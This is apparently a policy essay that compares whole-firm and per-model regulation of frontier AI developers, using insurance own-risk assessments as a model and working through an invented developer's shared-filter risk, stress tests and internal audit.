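Lawmakers could define training more carefully, but the definition would soon become very complicated. Should it count the computing power used to generate training data, or spent on failed training runs? If a covered model invents a more efficient design, would the law cover a new model that uses it and needs far less computing power? Developers will prefer whichever answers keep them below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out repeated and discarded work would let them keep substantial parts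 of development away from oversight.

A law could instead cover any model that shows dangerous behaviour, but developers would then have a reason not to look for it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might have a very capable AI agent without knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Together they could be far more dangerous than either alone. A developer might also fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or use a faulty model to train its other models and monitor the company's security. A rule about the properties of one model would fail to cover many of these dangers.

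They therefore suggest a trigger based on spending. For example, the law could cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. These companies change more slowly than their models do, so lawmakers would not have to update the trigger as often.

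Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid, in which one powerful model brings the whole company under the law. California's SB 53 already combines a computing threshold with a revenue threshold for its strictest duties. According to Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 expanded compliance guide for frontier AI developers*, the revenue figure includes affiliated companies, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid those duties by splitting itself up. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier, and they point out that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one.

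Their comparison with finance rests on how quickly a product can become dangerous. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, but a medicine's maker usually can't make it riskier once it has left the factory. US law therefore regulates many financial companies as whole firms and regulates medicines individually. The missing filters on Anthropic's feedback platforms resemble a failure in a bank's processes, because a company setting removed the protection without any change to the models.

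Regulating the company also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. A company-wide assessment would cover a developer's chatbot, coding assistant and research assistant whether they came from one training run or three.

### The strongest objections

A month before Ball and Ramakrishnan published their proposal, an expert group working at the request of California's governor reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. Thresholds based on a company's size could also cover a huge business in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

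A threshold based on AI spending largely avoids the second problem, but not the first. If a company builds a dangerous model for $200 million, the $1 billion rule doesn't apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case.

In its general advice on thresholds, the California report also recommends considering how early a quantity becomes known and whether outsiders can check it. A company knows its budget before it trains a model, which favours a spending rule. But outsiders may not be able to see a private company's research budget, and its plans for the year are even harder to verify. The report warns that a law can fail if companies alone decide whether it applies to them, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

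Other critics would keep the focus on models and improve the test. The Institute for Law & AI prefers computing thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal AI centre write a definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and could change as models improve. Such a definition would track the danger more closely than spending or computing power, if evaluators could measure the relevant capabilities reliably and early enough.

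Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer repair the model's safeguards, withdraw it or see everything people do with it, so the model is closer to the medicine than to the bank's product. The California report notes that developers of open models may find it hard to track their effects, and suggests collecting figures from the websites that host them. A whole-firm assessment could still include such a model, much as a life insurer has to account for policies it stopped selling decades ago. But the developer could do little about what it found, so the assessment before release matters most for these models.

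A company-wide view can also hide a specific danger. The federal agency that supervised AIG as a whole barely examined its swaps unit. Similarly, a long report on an AI company could cover an alarming model in one reassuring paragraph.

### Duties at both levels

The history of financial regulation gives less support for choosing between the two levels than Ball and Ramakrishnan's parallel might suggest. They cite Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz's *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019), which describes two ways governments responded to the 2008 crisis. One was to single out firms, such as large insurers, that could endanger the financial system. The other was to regulate risky activities, whichever firm carried them out. Kress and colleagues argue that the two approaches complement each other.

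Regulators have sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the one Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* describes how a US financial stability council decided to single out firms only if rules on activities could not deal with the threat. International insurance regulation also shifted towards activities, according to the same report. These changes concerned dangers to the financial system, so they did not remove an insurer's duty to assess its own solvency.

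For AI, whole-firm and per-model assessments guard against opposite mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, including Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2026) warns against "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about all of it. The paper calls for auditors to consider how a company's software, hardware and decision-making interact, and to include models the company never releases. A Model Report helps to prevent the opposite mistake of approving the whole company without examining its parts.

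Europe could combine the duties by keeping the Model Report for every model with systemic risk, however small its developer. It could also require a whole-firm assessment from any developer that has more than one such model or relies heavily on unreleased models to build its products. A small company with one dangerous model would still have to assess that model fully. If a company had nine such models that all depended on the same filter, it would also have to assess the risk of sharing it. The whole-firm requirement would need no spending threshold because it would depend on how much risk there is to add up across the company, but regulators would still have to define heavy reliance on unreleased models.

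### What the assessment could contain

The design below is hypothetical. It follows the order of the ORSA and takes some of its parts from AI research, which is named where it is used. The rest, including every detail of the example, is invented.

This example uses the developer with five models and a shared filter, in the version where half of each model's risk comes from the filter and half from the model's own faults. The developer also has a sixth, unreleased model that writes training data for some of the others and maintains the filter's code.

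A whole-firm assessment would begin with an inventory of the developer's models, the ways people can reach each one, and the developer's own uses of them. The inventory would include small models that only act as safeguards, old models still on sale, and any published weights. It would also include contractors and suppliers, since both failures on Anthropic's feedback platforms involved contractors' access. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers have no standard way to list what their systems depend on or who is responsible where systems connect, so the first inventory would probably have gaps.

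**Map what the models share.** *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about AI agents in finance, recommends recording shared components in the inventory, keeping track of their versions and having someone independent review them. Its examples include the underlying model, standard prompts, tools and the document collections that agents consult. An AI developer could add filters, training data, tests and computing infrastructure. Part of the invented developer's map might look like this:

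| | Uses the shared filter | Covered by central monitoring | Trained on the internal model's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phone model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Older model, still on sale | Yes | Yes | No |
| Internal model | No | Yes | No |

Each column shows how many models one fault could affect. A faulty filter would expose all five public models, and bad training data could damage three. The phone model runs on customers' devices, which the company doesn't monitor, so it might never find out if the filter failed there.

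**The developer runs scenarios across the whole list.** It considers what a criminal group could do with all the models together, not just with one, as in a Model Report. The group might use the phone model, which nobody monitors, to plan an attack on a hospital, and use the coding model only to write a few harmless-looking pieces of software. The developer counts the group once, however many models it uses. Murray and colleagues argue that mapping out an attack like this is valuable even before anyone adds numbers, because it can show how different abilities combine and which step is the bottleneck. If the attack depends on the coding model, stricter checks on that model may achieve more than small improvements to all five.

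The developer could set a limit for the whole company and divide it among the sources of risk. Suppose it keeps its limit of a 0.5% chance per year of a severe event from any of its activities. It could allow 0.1% for the shared filter, 0.05% for each public model's own faults and 0.05% for internal use, and keep 0.1% in reserve for dangers it has overlooked.

Dividing the limit this way avoids a problem that insurers have with correlations. The developer can stay within 0.5% without estimating any, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't be higher than the sum of their separate chances, however closely they are related. If the events tend to coincide, the sum will be too high, but a safety limit is better served by an overestimate than an underestimate. In the example, the filter's risk just fits its share, while each model's own faults carry twice the risk they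 are allowed. The developer would have to improve the models, withdraw some of them or justify a different division.

The developer also needs a limit for faults that affect many models at once. Insurers have similar rules, such as a maximum loss from any single catastrophe, and Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety engineering rule that no single failure should cause loss of life. The developer might decide that no single fault may remove the weapons protection from more than three models. It would currently break that rule, because all five of its models depend on one filter.

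The developer could move two models onto a separate filter. Either filter might then fail, so the chance of a severe event would rise even as the worst event became smaller. Putting a second filter behind the first on all five models would help with both limits, as long as one fault couldn't disable both filters.

The finance paper also supports having two kinds of limit. It sets limits for an agent's individual tasks and for all the agents together, because a coordinated failure could exceed the overall limit without exceeding any individual one. It argues that agents built on the same underlying model tend to fail together, so a company should add up their losses in full, with no diversification benefit. It hasn't been established that an AI developer's models fail this way, and five different models may have less in common than five copies of one agent. Adding up their losses in full is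 therefore a cautious starting point for the developer.

**The developer would test the result forwards and backwards.** In a stress test, it might suppose that the filter stops working for a week, then work out how soon staff would notice, which models they could switch off and whether they could handle five incidents at once. Staff could shut down the chatbot in minutes, but they couldn't shut down the copies already on people's phones.

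A reverse stress test starts from a disaster and works back to its causes. Suppose criminals have been getting help from all five models for a month and nobody at the company knows. Ziosi and colleagues explain that nuclear engineers trace a failure back to its possible causes with a diagram called a fault tree. If the developer has two filters in place, both must have failed. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But the developer may discover that one setting can turn off both filters, and that the chance of someone changing it by mistake is 1 in 10,000. The disaster is then about 100 times as likely as first calculated. The obvious remedy is to control the filters separately, which makes sense even if both probabilities are badly wrong.

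**Finally, the developer decides whether the total risk is acceptable and says when that decision expires.** Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list their assumptions and lapse when an important one no longer holds. The same rule would suit this decision. The invented developer might accept its total risk only while the two filters have separate controls and a person reviews every change the internal model makes to them. If staff dropped that review, the company would have to reconsider its decision about all five models.

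### Checking it inside the company

A developer could follow all these steps on paper and still have a filter that doesn't work. Someone inside the company who did not write the assessment should therefore check it. Commitment 8 of the Code already requires a developer to make someone responsible for checking that its risk management is adequate. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose using internal auditors, who report directly to the board, and divide their work into three levels. Applied to the shared filter, the checks might look like this:

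| Level | What the auditors check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the filter stops dangerous requests, including disguised ones | Dangers outside the filter's reach, such as theft of the model |
| System | Whether staff would notice a failure and could contain it | How often attackers get past the filter |
| Governance | Who may change the filter, and who decides on releases | Whether the filter works at all |

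Gomez and colleagues judge model-level checks to be the most direct, but also the most expensive and disruptive. These checks go out of date quickly as attackers find new tricks. Governance checks are the cheapest and last longest, but can miss the actual state of a company's systems. Their example is Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk-management procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed known weaknesses in its software.

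Checking all three levels costs the most, but auditors may find a problem at one level that they missed at another. It is also the best protection against a specific danger being overlooked in a company-wide report, because someone has to test the filter as well as read the policy about it.

### Is it useful before anyone can measure the total?

Insurance supervisors face a similar question in countries that don't yet have risk-based capital rules. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026) suggests that these countries, especially those with small supervisory agencies and less developed insurance markets, can introduce an ORSA first and use what they learn to write the capital formula later.

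The reasoning is that a good formula needs data and skills that neither the insurers nor the supervisor has at the start. Insurers learn to identify and measure their risks as they prepare their ORSAs. The supervisor then sees which risks the insurers consider most serious, how they reduce them, what stress tests they run and how much capital they think is prudent. This helps the supervisor decide what the formula should include and how large each charge should be. The supervisor can't simply copy the insurers' figures, though. The IAIS warns that only stress tests of the right severity are suitable for setting capital requirements.

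IAIS also says that supervisors should begin with trial reports, ask for descriptions of risks and governance before complicated calculations, give insurers feedback and train their own staff. They should expect less from small insurers. They may also set some common scenarios so that they can compare insurers' results, while each insurer adds its own. IAIS expects the process to take several years in many countries.

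A first Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) takes so much work that some insurers pay outsiders to write it and learn little from it. Reports without a common format are long and hard to compare. Insurers also have to trust that their supervisor won't punish them for describing their weaknesses openly.

The evidence that this sequence works is limited. IAIS's main case study is a 2024 trial in Peru, which found that market risk and life risk were the largest measurable risks. Standard templates and a common model made the insurers' results easier to compare. But that model was a risk-based capital formula that Peru already had, and insurers used it as their main method. The trial shows that an ORSA can work alongside a formula, but it is weaker evidence about starting without one.

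The argument still applies in part to AI developers. The AI Office could ask now for inventories, maps of shared safeguards and a few common scenarios, since none of these requires a probability. If four developers all found that one filter protected most of their models, the Office could make the loss of that filter a standard test. It would learn less about how much total risk to allow. Insurance supervisors can start from insurers' own capital targets, but AI developers rarely state how much total risk they would accept. There are also too few developers for an average across them to mean much.

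### Where the comparison with insurance breaks down

An ORSA mainly protects an insurer's ability to pay its policyholders, while an AI developer's assessment would mainly concern harm to outsiders. This affects what the developer should compare its risks with.

Ziosi and colleagues describe two established ways of deciding how much risk an organisation should accept. The first bases the limit on how much the organisation can bear without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. The second requires it to reduce safety risks as far as is reasonably practicable. An ORSA mostly follows the first. For an AI developer, using the first alone could give absurd results, because a rich company could bear the losses from more deaths than a poor one could. The second, combined with a firm upper limit on the remaining risk, suits public safety better.

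A developer also can't use reinsurance the way an insurer does. If it buys liability cover, another company will pay some of the compensation, but Ziosi and colleagues leave such transfers out of their review of safety measures because they don't reduce harm. In place of capital, a developer's assessment could examine how quickly the company can detect a failure, withdraw a model and help the people affected. These abilities limit the damage, but they can't reverse harms such as deaths.

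Incentives are also a reason to trust a developer's self-assessment less than an insurer's. An insurer that underestimates its risks may lose its own money, and its managers may lose their jobs, but if a developer underestimates the risk of a pandemic, most of the harm would fall on other people.

The comparison does hold on one smaller point. A developer that runs short of money might cut the staff who maintain its filters and monitor its models. A whole-firm assessment should therefore cover whether the company could afford to keep its safeguards running in a bad year, which an assessment of a single model would probably leave out.

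### False precision, duplication and cost

A single company-wide figure might look more reliable than it is. Ziosi and colleagues note that numerical scores are easier to add up and compare but can hide uncertainty, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of harm. If the invented developer's true risk could be anywhere between 0.05% and 5%, it would be misleading to report a risk of 0.48% and say that this is within the 0.5% limit.

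That is a good reason to publish ranges and keep deaths separate from financial losses, but not to avoid numbers altogether. Murray and colleagues point out that figures help people find the source of a disagreement. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may discover that one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000. Some of the most useful figures are simple counts that require no probability estimate, such as how many models depend on the same filter.

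Duplication is easier to avoid, because the whole-firm assessment can refer to the test results in each Model Report and concentrate on what the models share. Making a developer repeat its biological test results in another document would waste effort, and the AI Office might then have to work out which version was correct.

The cost of the assessment would depend on how complicated the company is. For a developer with one model and little internal use, it might add a few pages to the Model Report. For one that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, a team of 20 people at $1 million each would take 2% of that budget. The main constraint is probably staff time rather than money, because the same specialists also have to test models and respond to incidents. Keeping them away from that work could make the company less safe, so the first version should be short.

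### Three routes to adoption

The AI Act attaches its strictest duties to models, so a trigger like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would probably require amending the Act. There are three less drastic options.

The clearest result would come from adding a measure to the Code that requires developers with several models to assess their aggregate risk and decide whether it is acceptable. But the Code is voluntary, and a company that signed the current text might refuse a stricter one. Drafters would also have to specify a method that nobody has yet tried on a whole AI company.

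The AI Office could instead publish guidance asking developers to include a method for finding shared failures in the yearly assessment of the Framework. This would be faster, and a developer could include its inventory, map and stress tests in the same assessment. But the Office can only use guidance to interpret the Code, so a developer could still decline to reach a conclusion about its total risk.

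Companies could start reporting voluntarily right away, with Anthropic's Risk Reports as a model. But they can stop at any time, and the least careful companies may never report at all.

IAIS's advice to begin with trials suggests combining the three. A few developers could write trial assessments for the AI Office, using one common scenario, such as the failure of their most widely shared safeguard. The Office could turn the parts that worked into guidance on the Framework, and leave a binding decision on total risk for a later version of the Code. To get honest answers, it would have to tell developers beforehand how it might use what they disclosed. It could agree not to penalise a company merely for finding that too many of its models depend on one filter, though it could hardly promise to ignore a serious danger.
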